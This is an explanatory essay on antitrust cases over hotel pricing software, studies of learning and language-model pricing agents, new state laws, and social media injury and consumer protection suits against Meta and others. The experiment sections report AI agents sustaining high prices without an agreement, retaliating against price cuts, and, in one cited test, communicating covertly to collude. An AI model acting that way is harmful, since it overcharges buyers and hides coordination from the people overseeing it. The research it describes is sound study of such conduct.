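The hotels, which included Caesars Palace, Wynn and Treasure Island, licensed GuestRev, a program owned by the software company Cendyn. Each hotel supplied its own prices and bookings, and GuestRev recommended room prices at least once a day, taking competitors' public prices into account. Cendyn advertised that its customers accepted 90% of the recommendations.

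The guests in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* first claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another to follow the software's prices. The trial judge found too little to suggest such an agreement, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal. Their remaining argument was that the hotels' separate licences for the software had together raised prices. In 2025, Judge Carlos Bea of the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument and upheld the dismissal of the case.

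Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. A software licence is a contract, but Bea found that these licences did not restrain competition for hotel guests, because each hotel still stood to gain by undercutting its rivals. He compared GuestRev to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but they would have as much reason to compete as before. The licences also left each hotel free to reject a recommendation or use other software. Bea contrasted this with a 1960 case in which California car dealers broke the law by agreeing among themselves on a price list and circulating it, even though the list bound nobody.

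The guests wanted courts to examine the effects of any such contract if higher prices followed. Bea objected that a hotel would then have to defend its room prices after hiring someone to paint the dining room. The comparison is weak because a painter does not advise hotels on what to charge. His broader point, that a higher price does not by itself show that anyone has stopped competing, is stronger.

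The Justice Department had supported the guests, arguing that competitors can break the law by accepting an invitation to act together, for example by signing up with the same software provider, even if they never deal with each other directly (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it on 20 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

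Bea wrote that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them. He also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outsider binding control of its prices. Many shops that use AI agents may be doing something close to this.

### The Atlantic City casinos

Guests of five casino-hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey, sued over the same software, and a trial judge dismissed their case too. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, revived it in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of price fixing by algorithm survive a motion to dismiss. At that stage judges assume the complaint is true and ask whether it describes a plausible violation.

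These guests alleged that the software combined each casino's private prices and bookings with those of its rivals, and that the casinos knew it. They also alleged that the casinos had acted against their own interests. Casinos make most of their money from gambling, so they have a strong reason to fill empty rooms cheaply. Yet in 2022 the five casinos allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Judge Theodore McKee wrote that he could think of no explanation other than collusion. General inflation of about 14% over those three years explains part of the price increase. Inflation explains less of the change from 2017 to 2019, when occupancy allegedly fell by 8% and room revenue rose by about 22%.

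McKee borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC. If a man named Bob is not allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) suggests that the two rulings may not conflict, because only the Atlantic City guests alleged that the software pooled private data. That seems right, given the question Bea left open. The appeals court sent the Atlantic City case back to the trial court, where the guests will have to prove how the software worked and that the casinos had agreed to follow it.

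### Why the law requires an agreement

Because price fixing requires an agreement, sellers who watch each other's prices and knowingly keep their own high do not violate Section 1. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. McKee explained that it happens in markets with few sellers because each expects the others to notice and match a price cut, so nobody cuts. Buyers can pay as much as they would to a cartel.

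The rule exists partly because courts would struggle to write an order against such behaviour. A judge can order cartel members to stop meeting, but cannot sensibly order a hotel to ignore the prices next door when setting its own. The FTC once used its own statute, which also bans unfair methods of competition, against makers of a petrol additive. It ordered them to stop practices such as announcing price increases well in advance, although it had not shown that they had agreed on them. A federal appeals court overturned the order in 1984, requiring evidence that the firms had meant to harm competition or had no legitimate business reason for what they did.

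People find it hard to keep prices high without talking, because they misread one another's signals and notice price cuts late. Software removes much of that difficulty.

### Two sellers and a kettle

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them $20. Every day 100 people buy one from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. Nobody will pay more than $30. Prices are in whole dollars.

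If the shops compete hard, the price falls to about $21. Each shop then sells 50 kettles a day and earns $50. Neither can gain by cutting its price further, because the next step down is to sell at cost. A single owner of both shops would charge $30 and earn $1,000 a day, or $500 per shop.

Now suppose both shops charge $30. If one cuts its price to $29, it sells all 100 kettles and earns $900 that day, $400 more than before. But if the other shop responds by dropping to $21 and the price cutter has to follow, each earns $50 a day for as long as the price war lasts. Each day of the price war costs the price cutter $450 compared with staying at $30, so even one day makes the cut unprofitable.

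If the price war would never end, a shop does better to stay at $30 as long as

d ≥ (900 − 500) / (900 − 50) ≈ 0.47

where d is the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Any normal business values tomorrow's dollar at far more than 47 cents.

The faster a rival responds to a price cut, the less the shop that made it gains. If the rival took a week to notice, the shop would gain $2,800, and it would take a price war of more than six days to wipe that out. If the rival's software responded within an hour, the gain would be about $17. Neither shop has to say anything to the other, and buyers together pay $900 a day more than they would under competition.

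### Programs that learn to punish a price cut

Nobody has to program the price war. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed this with Q-learning, an older AI technique. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates how much each possible price will earn in the long run, given the prices that both sellers charged last time. After each round it updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

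new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit this round + d × best estimate for the next round)

Here a sets how fast the program learns, and d again discounts future profit. If a kettle program tries $29, it records a $900 profit. But its estimate of future profit may then be low, because the other program has learned that responding to a cut earns more than staying at $30 and selling nothing. The entry for $29 can then fall below the entry for $30, and the program stops cutting.

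Calvano's team had two such programs compete in a simulated market, each selling a slightly different product. Each unit cost $1 to supply. The competitive price was about $1.47, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was about $1.92. The programs ended up with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices rose back within a few rounds. With four sellers, profits were only about 56% of the way to the monopoly level.

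The programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to stabilize. Even if they changed prices every five minutes, that would take eight years, and a competitor could exploit them in the meantime.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which could easily buy pricing software from 2017. Stephanie Assad and three other economists inferred which stations had bought it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station changed its prices. Where two stations competed, margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost) did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by an average of 28%, according to an early version of the study. The rise took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs learning.

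Stations with no competitor nearby did not raise their margins after adopting pricing software, which is hard to explain if the software only predicted demand better. However, the economists, who published the study in 2024, could not see the programs at work.

### Experiments with language models

A language model has already learned about business from its training text, so it does not need 850,000 rounds of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano's team had used. Each agent set a price in each of 300 rounds. It saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or say that the competitor was also a program,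 and the agents could not exchange messages.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One included a reminder not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the other a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit wording led to much higher prices and profits close to the monopoly maximum, which is about $34 a round for each seller, compared with $22 under competition. A shopkeeper could easily choose the profit wording without expecting it to affect competition.

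To see why prices stayed high, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a price about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. The agents also responded to each other's price cuts. Under the profit wording, a $1 cut by one agent was followed by a cut of about 10 cents by the other in the next round. Under the undercutting wording, the second cut was 2 cents. These responses are much weaker than the price war in the kettle example, so fear of retaliation probably explains only part of the result.

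These agents are now several generations old, but when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, they again found prices above the competitive level.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer, as with the kettles. The outcome depended heavily on how sellers set up their agents. Agents that chose a new price every round, after seeing the full record of both sellers' prices, kept prices high when they faced each other. When both agents instead made a new pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds, each from a summary of its own results, prices soon fell close to cost.

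The researchers then changed one feature at a time, with five runs of each version. The two changes that lowered prices most were hiding the competitor's price and replacing the full record with a summary, though the results varied widely between runs. When the agents could see the full record and the competitor's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed how to influence or respond to the competitor, compared with 3% to 6% when they could see neither.

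Sellers have a reason to adopt such agents even when prices do not rise. Over 2,000 rounds, the agents that worked from summaries took 71% to 72% of the profits against each of four older learning programs, mainly by undercutting them, which benefits customers. But an agent that set a price every round also faced a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. The agent matched the program's price from the third round on, and both reached the highest allowed price in round 21.

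High prices could also collapse. One program that based its price on its competitor's past prices stayed just below an agent's high price and took 71% of the profits over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell sharply.

Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents used other ways of communicating to collude. A case like that would be easier to bring under existing law, because the messages would be evidence of an agreement, like the landlords' chat about rent increases. If no employee knew about the messages, a court would still have to decide whether the firms had agreed to anything.

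### How much the experiments prove

Most of these experiments had two sellers, fixed costs and customers who behaved according to a formula. Real sellers face new competitors, changing costs and shoppers who wait for a sale. Calvano's programs earned less as the number of sellers grew. In the market with identical products, most older programs didn't keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination. One program was unusual, and 20 of the 21 markets that excluded it had reached competitive prices after 10 million rounds. Fish and colleagues accept that their market leaves out many real-world complexities.

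Software can also lower prices. McKee's opinion cites a 2019 study by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts make sellers more tempted to undercut each other when customers are willing to pay a lot. The buildings that adopted rent-setting software cut rents more than others in bad times. A shopping agent that compared every seller's price for its user would also increase the reward for being cheapest.

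These objections are reasons not to ban pricing software altogether, but they don't show that silent coordination is rare. The petrol study found it where a few sellers compete over nearly identical products and can see each other's prices, and many local markets are like that. Firms are also adopting AI pricing quickly. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta, have begun to use generative AI for pricing. They also cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms did, though weaker competition may not be the cause. The evidence is enough to show that separate programs can raise prices without an agreement, but not how often they do.

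### New laws in California and New York

Suppose two kettle shops each use an AI agent that reads the other's website, and both end up charging $30. Federal antitrust law probably does not apply, because neither shop agreed to anything. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That warning is fair where there is a conspiracy, but if each agent reached $30 separately, there may be no violation.

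California amended its antitrust law in October 2025 through AB 325, which took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, including public data, to influence prices. If both kettle shops used the same AI pricing product, it might well qualify. But the law prohibits using such an algorithm only as part of a conspiracy, or while coercing someone else into adopting its recommended price. Neither shop has done either, so AB 325 would not apply to them.

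The law has more effect at the start of a lawsuit. Customers suing under California's antitrust law need only describe a plausible conspiracy, without also giving facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. The Las Vegas guests who dropped their conspiracy claim might have kept it under that standard. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

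New York's rent law, also passed in October 2025, comes closer to removing the need for an agreement. It applies to software that collects data such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly uses those recommendations to set rents counts as having made an illegal agreement, even without contact with other landlords. The law does not exempt public data, so it goes further than RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department, which lets the company use public listings.

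RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, a month before it took effect. It argued that recommending a rent is speech, and that the First Amendment does not let a state ban advice drawn from public information. The objection has some force, because a letting agent who read the same listings could give the same advice. But a landlord who lets software set the rent automatically is setting a price, and governments routinely regulate prices.

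This law is the most likely of the new ones to cover agents that never exchange private data. An AI agent that gathered several competitors' advertised rents and recommended a rent to its landlord could fit the definition, though a court might decide that software working for a single landlord does not coordinate. The law applies only to homes, so it would not help people buying other things, such as kettles.

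Under New York's other 2025 law, a seller that uses an algorithm to set a price from a customer's personal data must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the notice was unconstitutional compelled speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, and the law took effect the next month.

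This duty applies whether or not sellers share data or agree on prices. If a kettle shop showed 10,000 personalised prices without the notice, it could in theory owe $10 million, even though no customer could prove a loss. But a shop can comply and still charge as much as it likes. The law also does not apply if both shops charge everybody $30, because their agents are not using personal data.

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing programs that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing competitors, whether or not anybody agreed to use them. Investigators can feed a program a series of price cuts and record its responses, whereas courts cannot inspect what a human manager would do after a price cut. Fish and colleagues ran a similar test by going back to earlier rounds and changing an agent's notes.

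A ban like this could apply to the two kettle shops, but enforcing it would be difficult. A language model has no fixed pricing rule to read, and Bichler and colleagues found that checking the model and its instructions is not enough. Regulators would have to test each agent with the information its seller gives it and against the kinds of competitors it faces. They would also need a way to tell an agent that punishes price cuts from one that matches them to keep its customers, since competition law is usually meant to encourage sellers to match a competitor's lower price.

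## The social media injury trial and the school district's claim for costs

Antitrust law can compensate people who paid too much, but people made ill by an app, and schools that have to deal with the consequences, must rely on ordinary tort law. In March 2026 a California jury awarded a young woman $6 million for depression and anxiety, which courts already treated as injuries. A judge let a rural Kentucky school district's claim go to trial even though the district had lost only money and staff time. The companies it had sued settled.

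### K.G.M.'s claim against Meta and YouTube

Court papers identify the woman only as K.G.M. She is 20 and said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). She sued Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

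Her lawyers accused the other two companies of negligence in designing their apps and failing to warn of the risks. They argued that endless scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made the apps too hard for a child to put down. They did not sue over the posts she had seen, because Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online platforms from liability for content posted by others.

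The jurors saw internal Meta documents, including one with the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority.

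On 25 March the jury found for K.G.M. on every question about negligence and failure to warn. The vote was ten to two, Good Morning America reported, and California requires nine of twelve jurors in a civil case. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate for a loss. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives their shares of the punitive damages as $2.1 million and $900,000. Meta owes $4.2 million in total, or about eleven minutes of its revenue.

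### How she proved the cause

Depression has many causes, and K.G.M.'s medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home. Her therapist had never recorded social media use as a factor. The companies added that there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness.

The jurors had to decide whether K.G.M.'s compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her illness. Under California law, that means a factor that a reasonable person would think contributed more than trivially to the harm. She did not have to rule out the other causes, so a juror could believe that the abuse had done most of the damage and still find for her.

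Much of the evidence came from K.G.M. herself. The internal documents were better evidence of what the companies knew than of what had happened to her. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, compared herself with others until she developed body dysmorphia (a distressing fixation on supposed flaws in one's appearance), and ran to the school bathroom to count the likes on her posts. Her lawyers unrolled a 35-foot collage of hundreds of selfies she had posted, many of them altered with beauty filters.

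Meta's lawyer Ashley Simonsen had a good reply to the argument about design. She said before the trial that Facebook also has notifications and endless scrolling, but K.G.M. "isn't addicted to Facebook, because she isn't addicted to its content" (Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*). If the same features addicted her to one app but not the other, something else must have made the difference. But this shows only that content mattered. If both the content and the endless feed were needed to keep her on Instagram, the feed was still a substantial factor.

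Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the verdict on 9 June. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", and reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. When reviewing a jury's verdict, a judge mainly asks whether reasonable jurors could have decided as they did, so her ruling does not settle the scientific dispute.

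### Why a diagnosable illness mattered

Her lawyers called the problem addiction. The main American psychiatric manual lists depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia as disorders, but not "social media addiction". California does not strictly require a diagnosis. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980) its Supreme Court allowed negligence claims for emotional distress without physical injury if the distress was serious, meaning that a reasonable person could not cope with it. English courts, however, require a recognised psychiatric illness. In either country a diagnosis helps to show that the suffering is real, when it began and what treatment costs, and it lets experts draw on research about other patients.

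Someone who sleeps badly, loses two hours a day to an app or finds it harder to concentrate has none of this. Even if a court accepted the claim, a five-week trial with expert witnesses would cost far more than the person could recover in damages.

The second test case showed that light use of an app weakens a claim. R.K.C., a boy from Florida, opened his Instagram and Facebook accounts about six months before suing. By Meta's figures, he spent an average of 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. He settled confidentially with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta without payment in July, days before jury selection (Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026)). Jessica Nall, a lawyer at Withers who commented on the case, said that such light use makes it hard to blame a design feature. The boy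 could have argued that the few things he saw were harmful, but that would have strengthened Meta's defence under Section 230.

Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticised the counting of violations in New Mexico, warned against reading much into either result, because both sides choose which cases reach a jury. He is waiting for the appeal courts to rule on Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

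Nearly 3,000 similar cases are before Kuhl. She joined the claims of two minors, S.J. and K.D.B., in a trial due to start on 28 October 2026, over the companies' objection that differences between the two cases would confuse the jury. She set further trials for March and August 2027 (Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* (2026)). At one case every five months, the court would need 1,250 years to try them all, so the early trials are meant to help the two sides agree on settlement amounts for the rest. At $6 million each, 3,000 cases would cost $18 billion, but many of them are probably closer to R.K.C.'s than to K.G.M.'s.

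### The school district's bill

Breathitt County School District sued Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance in 2023, claiming that their apps made students use them compulsively and left the schools to deal with the effects. Federal courts sent this and about 1,200 similar suits to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. The companies asked her to dismiss the district's suit without a trial, and she refused on 9 February 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

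The district had spent little extra money. It claimed $62,330 for phone holders, monitoring software and educational programmes, and $2,183 for property that students damaged in a TikTok challenge. Staff time came to between $2.2 million and $3.0 million, at least 34 times those two amounts combined.

Small interruptions can add up to sums like that. If 100 teachers each lose ten minutes a day over a 175-day school year, together they lose about 2,900 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs the district about $117,000 a year, or nearly $1.2 million in ten years. No teacher would sue over ten minutes, but the district employs all of them and can combine the losses into one claim worth bringing.

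The companies objected that the district would have paid the same salaries anyway. They cited two old Kentucky cases about road accidents. In one, the court overturned an award because the jury had been allowed to consider up to $10,000 for lost time on thin evidence. Gonzalez Rogers found that neither case required a claimant to show lost earnings, so a jury could put a value on the time.

The estimates were open to challenge. An expert had asked teachers how many minutes of a typical day social media had taken from their teaching at various points since 2014, so they presumably had to remember days from about a decade earlier. The companies objected that the survey covered social media in general. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the question named all five of their platforms, and she let the jury decide how much weight to give the answers.

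Gonzalez Rogers also rejected the argument that the district had sued too late. Kentucky allows one year for a negligence claim, and the district had been filtering social media on its networks since about 2016. The superintendent estimated that from 2017 he had spent a fifth of his working time on the problem. But the year starts only when a claimant could reasonably have discovered both the harm and the wrong, and she saw no evidence that the district knew about the design defects. This rule also matters for harms from AI agents, because people often feel the effects long before they learn how the product works.

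### The economic loss rule in Kentucky

The companies also argued that they owed the district no duty because its loss was purely financial. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in a footnote, relying on her earlier ruling that Kentucky applies the economic loss rule only between parties to a contract. The district had no contract with the companies covering the alleged harm, so the rule did not bar its claim.

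The California businesses near the gas leak also had no contract with the gas company, and they lost. The economic loss rule can protect the terms of a contract or keep a defendant from being liable to people it has no contract with. On Judge Gonzalez Rogers's reading, Kentucky's version does only the first, but Kentucky's courts do not have to follow a federal judge's view of state law.

That reading would produce an odd result for AI agents. A stranger defrauded by someone's agent could get past the rule in Kentucky, though they would still have to prove that the developer owed them a duty. A user who overpaid $6 for a kettle might not get past it, because the user had accepted the supplier's terms.

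Without the rule, a court needs some other way to limit who can sue. Gonzalez Rogers relied on evidence that the companies had targeted schools. Meta had planned its growth on a "high-school-by-high-school basis", and one employee had written about optimising for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk". Snap's founder had been pleased to learn that students used Snapchat as a new way to pass notes in class. The judge reasoned that the districts' claims reached no further than the companies' targeting. New Jersey's highest court had allowed the airline's claim over the railway fire on similar grounds.

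The targeting argument identifies who can claim but does not keep the total small. Calvert (2026), in *Public Schools and Social Media Addiction*, cites an estimate that the districts want nearly $500 billion, or more than $400 million each on average. He asks how far the law should compensate "downstream" harm, meaning harm to someone other than the injured child. In 1999 two federal appeals courts rejected claims by union health funds that had paid to treat members who smoked, because the funds' losses were too remote from the tobacco companies' conduct. Breathitt's claim for teachers' time is stronger than the funds' claims, since the disruption took place in its own classrooms, but its claim for students' mental health care looks much more like theirs.

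### The May 2026 settlements

The trial was due to start in June, but TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled in the third week of May, and Meta followed on 21 May. Ortutay (2026), in *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs*, reported that the parties had not disclosed the terms and that the district had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to counter the harm to its students. Gonzalez Rogers had let the district ask for that money as damages, but not again as a remedy for public nuisance.

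Legal Examiner's *Kentucky School District Reaches $27 Million Social Media Settlement* later put the total at $27 million. By its account, Meta is paying $9 million, Snap and TikTok are paying $8 million each, and Google is paying a little over $2 million and providing training for teachers in using YouTube. The site is part of the legal marketing industry, but it attributes the figures to documents. None of the companies admitted wrongdoing or agreed to change its platform.

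If the figure is right, the district got less than half of what it had asked for, but at least nine times its estimate for lost staff time and more than its annual budget of $20 million to $25 million. It is unclear how much will go to its lawyers. Paying all 1,200 districts the same amount would cost about $32 billion. The companies may have paid a premium to keep the first of these cases away from a jury, two months after losing to K.G.M., so later districts cannot count on as much. Because the case settled, it produced no appeal ruling on lost time or the economic loss rule.

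### What Section 230 and the First Amendment removed

Long before the settlement, Gonzalez Rogers had narrowed the districts' case by deciding which of the features they complained about a jury could consider.

| A jury could consider | Section 230 or the First Amendment barred |
|---|---|
| Weak age checks | Endless feeds |
| Weak parental controls and notifications to parents | Algorithms that promote addictive use |
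| No time limits that users can choose to switch on | No time limits by default, and no blocks at night or in school hours |
| Obstacles to closing an account | Timing and clustering of notifications about other people's posts |
| Appearance filters, and edited images without labels | Very short, disappearing or private posts |
| Poor tools for reporting child abuse images | Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers, and publishing children's locations |

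The test is whether a claim would hold the company responsible as a publisher of other people's content. Deciding what to show and in what order is part of publishing, so the law protects endless feeds and the algorithms that fill them, but checking a user's age is not part of publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which followed a fatal car crash, the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because their complaint was about Snap's own tool. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), it barred a boy's negligent design claims against a dating app that had matched him with men who assaulted him, because matching users was part of publishing their content.

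The distinction left the district with an awkward argument about screen time. It could blame the companies for not offering good limits that a child could switch on, but not for failing to switch them on for everyone. Meta itself projected that more than 99% of teenage Instagram users would not use its time-limit feature, and only 0.38% of young people's Instagram accounts were enrolled in parental controls. The district blamed these figures on poor design, but they also suggest that better optional tools might have made little difference.

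The district's case on age checks was stronger. In a 2021 survey, 19.2% of Breathitt's sixth graders, most of whom are 11 or 12, reported checking social media every couple of minutes. Effective age checks would have kept most of them off the apps. Under Kentucky law, the district also did not have to separate the harm caused by the features it could sue over from the harm caused by protected features. It only had to show that the features it could sue over were a substantial cause.

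The duty to warn may be broader than the duty to design safely. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed warning claims where a company knew from its own information that specific features were harmful. A company could apparently be liable for not warning parents about an endless feed, even though it was legally free to build one.

Kuhl's jury in Los Angeles heard arguments about infinite scroll and constant notifications, which are similar to features that Gonzalez Rogers excluded. Section 230 is a federal statute and should mean the same in state and federal court. If California's appeal judges adopt Gonzalez Rogers's list, K.G.M. could lose her verdict or face a new trial limited to filters, age checks and similar features.

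### Whether an AI agent's own words are different

Section 230 covers only "information provided by another information content provider". That clearly includes a stranger's Instagram post, but probably not a sentence that an AI agent composes, because no other person wrote it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he distinguished AI-generated text from the sorting of other people's content. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

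A developer could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and answered the user's own prompt. That reply is weak when the agent invents something, as Air Canada's chatbot did, but stronger when the agent repeats a seller's description word for word.

If Section 230 does not apply, a claimant can sue over what an agent said. K.G.M.'s lawyers had to build their case around scrolling and notifications, but a person persuaded by an agent to stop taking their medicine could point to the message. The First Amendment would remain an obstacle, particularly for statements of opinion or about politics. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a case. False statements made to sell something get much less protection.

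A shopping agent does several things that the law might treat differently. Its developer would have the best chance of invoking Section 230 when the agent ranks other firms' listings, because that resembles the recommendation algorithms that Gonzalez Rogers put off limits. The defense would be weaker when the agent tells the user that a kettle is the cheapest available, because the statement is the agent's own, and when it pays for the kettle with the user's money, because a purchase is not publishing.

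## The states' consumer protection cases against Meta

K.G.M. had to prove that Instagram helped make her ill, and Breathitt County had to put a dollar value on its teachers' time. State attorneys general sued Meta over the same apps but did not have to prove that any particular person was injured. In August 2026 a judge brought New Mexico's award to $942 million, and 47 other states settled for at least $12.1 billion.

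### How the New Mexico jury counted violations

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, in a separate case from the data privacy one that later led to the $25 billion penalty. He claimed that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading young people about the dangers of its apps, and that the apps were a public nuisance. Jurors heard the first claim in February and March 2026. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second himself after a three-week trial in May. He reviewed the evidence on both claims in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

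The penalty depended mostly on the number of violations, each of which carried a maximum of $5,000. The judge told jurors to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or would not have used it if they had been. The jurors decided on 75,000 and imposed the maximum for each, a total of $375 million.

The jurors had Meta's own data but no list of names. The data showed an average of 180,116 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024, and the jurors' figure of 75,000 was about 42% of that. The average is itself uncertain. Only about 140,000 people of that age live in New Mexico at any one time, so some users probably had several accounts or had given a false age. But new teenagers joined every year, so 75,000 over the whole period is believable as a rough judgement.

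The jurors in the privacy case counted the same person again for each false statement, and Goldman objected to this. Counting each young person once is better because it ties every penalty to someone who would have decided differently with the missing information.

### Proving the cause for a population

For the nuisance claim, the state had to show that Meta's apps were a cause of a mental health crisis among its teenagers. Its main statistical witness, Zachary Ward, estimated what epidemiologists call the attributable fraction:

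attributable fraction = (observed rate − rate expected without social media) / observed rate

Ward used a 2023 state survey of school students and adjusted for the other risk factors it recorded. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with a concern. The figures imply that about 48 children in 100 had a concern and that 38 would have had one without social media. The share attributable to social media was 26% for symptoms of depression, and 40% for disordered eating among middle school students.

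These numbers don't show which depressed students would otherwise have been well. A student who sued with no evidence except the 26% would lose, because a civil claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The state could win with the same number because it was suing over the total harm. If a persuasive agent changed the minds of 2% of its users, individual users would face the same problem, and an attorney general could likewise sue over the total.

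The estimate's accuracy depends on the adjustments behind it. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones, and researchers cannot tell from a survey taken at one moment whether the unhappiness or the phone use came first. The psychologist Jean Twenge answered part of this objection when she testified that most studies that follow teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut down in experiments become less lonely and less depressed.

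Three of Meta's experts replied that the research does not definitively establish a cause. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who had weighed the evidence as a whole. He added that, even without the percentages, features that encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety and sleep loss. The evidence therefore seems to support the direction of the effect better than its exact size.

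Ward's figures also covered all social media, and teenagers use some other apps more. In a 2024 survey, 50% of American teenagers used Instagram every day and 20% used Facebook, compared with 73% for YouTube and 57% for TikTok. Biedscheid accepted this but relied on school officials who said that Instagram caused most of the trouble they saw. Their impressions are weaker evidence than the survey. He did not need to calculate Meta's exact share to find it liable, because he followed a California lead paint case in which the court held each company responsible if it was a substantial factor in the nuisance, even though others had contributed.

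### The factory and its pollution

Public nuisance cases usually concern things like smoke, sewage or noise. Meta argued that many private injuries do not amount to an interference with a public right. It compared itself to a polluting factory, saying that a court can order the factory to stop its emissions and repair the existing damage, but should not close it or force it to make something else.

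Biedscheid adopted the comparison but still ruled against Meta. He treated the apps as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the harm to children as pollution that spreads to schools, hospitals and the police. To show that a nuisance need not involve land, he cited a 1940 case in which New Mexico's highest court held that practising medicine without qualifications could be one. He also took the 75,000 violations the jury found as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable.

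The remedy for a public nuisance is abatement, which means stopping the harm and repairing its continuing effects. Unlike damages, it does not compensate for past losses, such as those of teenagers who became ill or schools that have already spent money. New Mexico asked for $3.7 billion for a 15-year plan. Biedscheid allowed five years, reasoning that a longer plan would treat harm that does not yet exist. He also deducted other companies' share of the harm and excluded the cost of new clinics. This left $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening and $33 million for awareness and prevention. If the plan's costs were spread evenly, five years would have cost about $1.2 billion, so the other deductions removed more than half of that.

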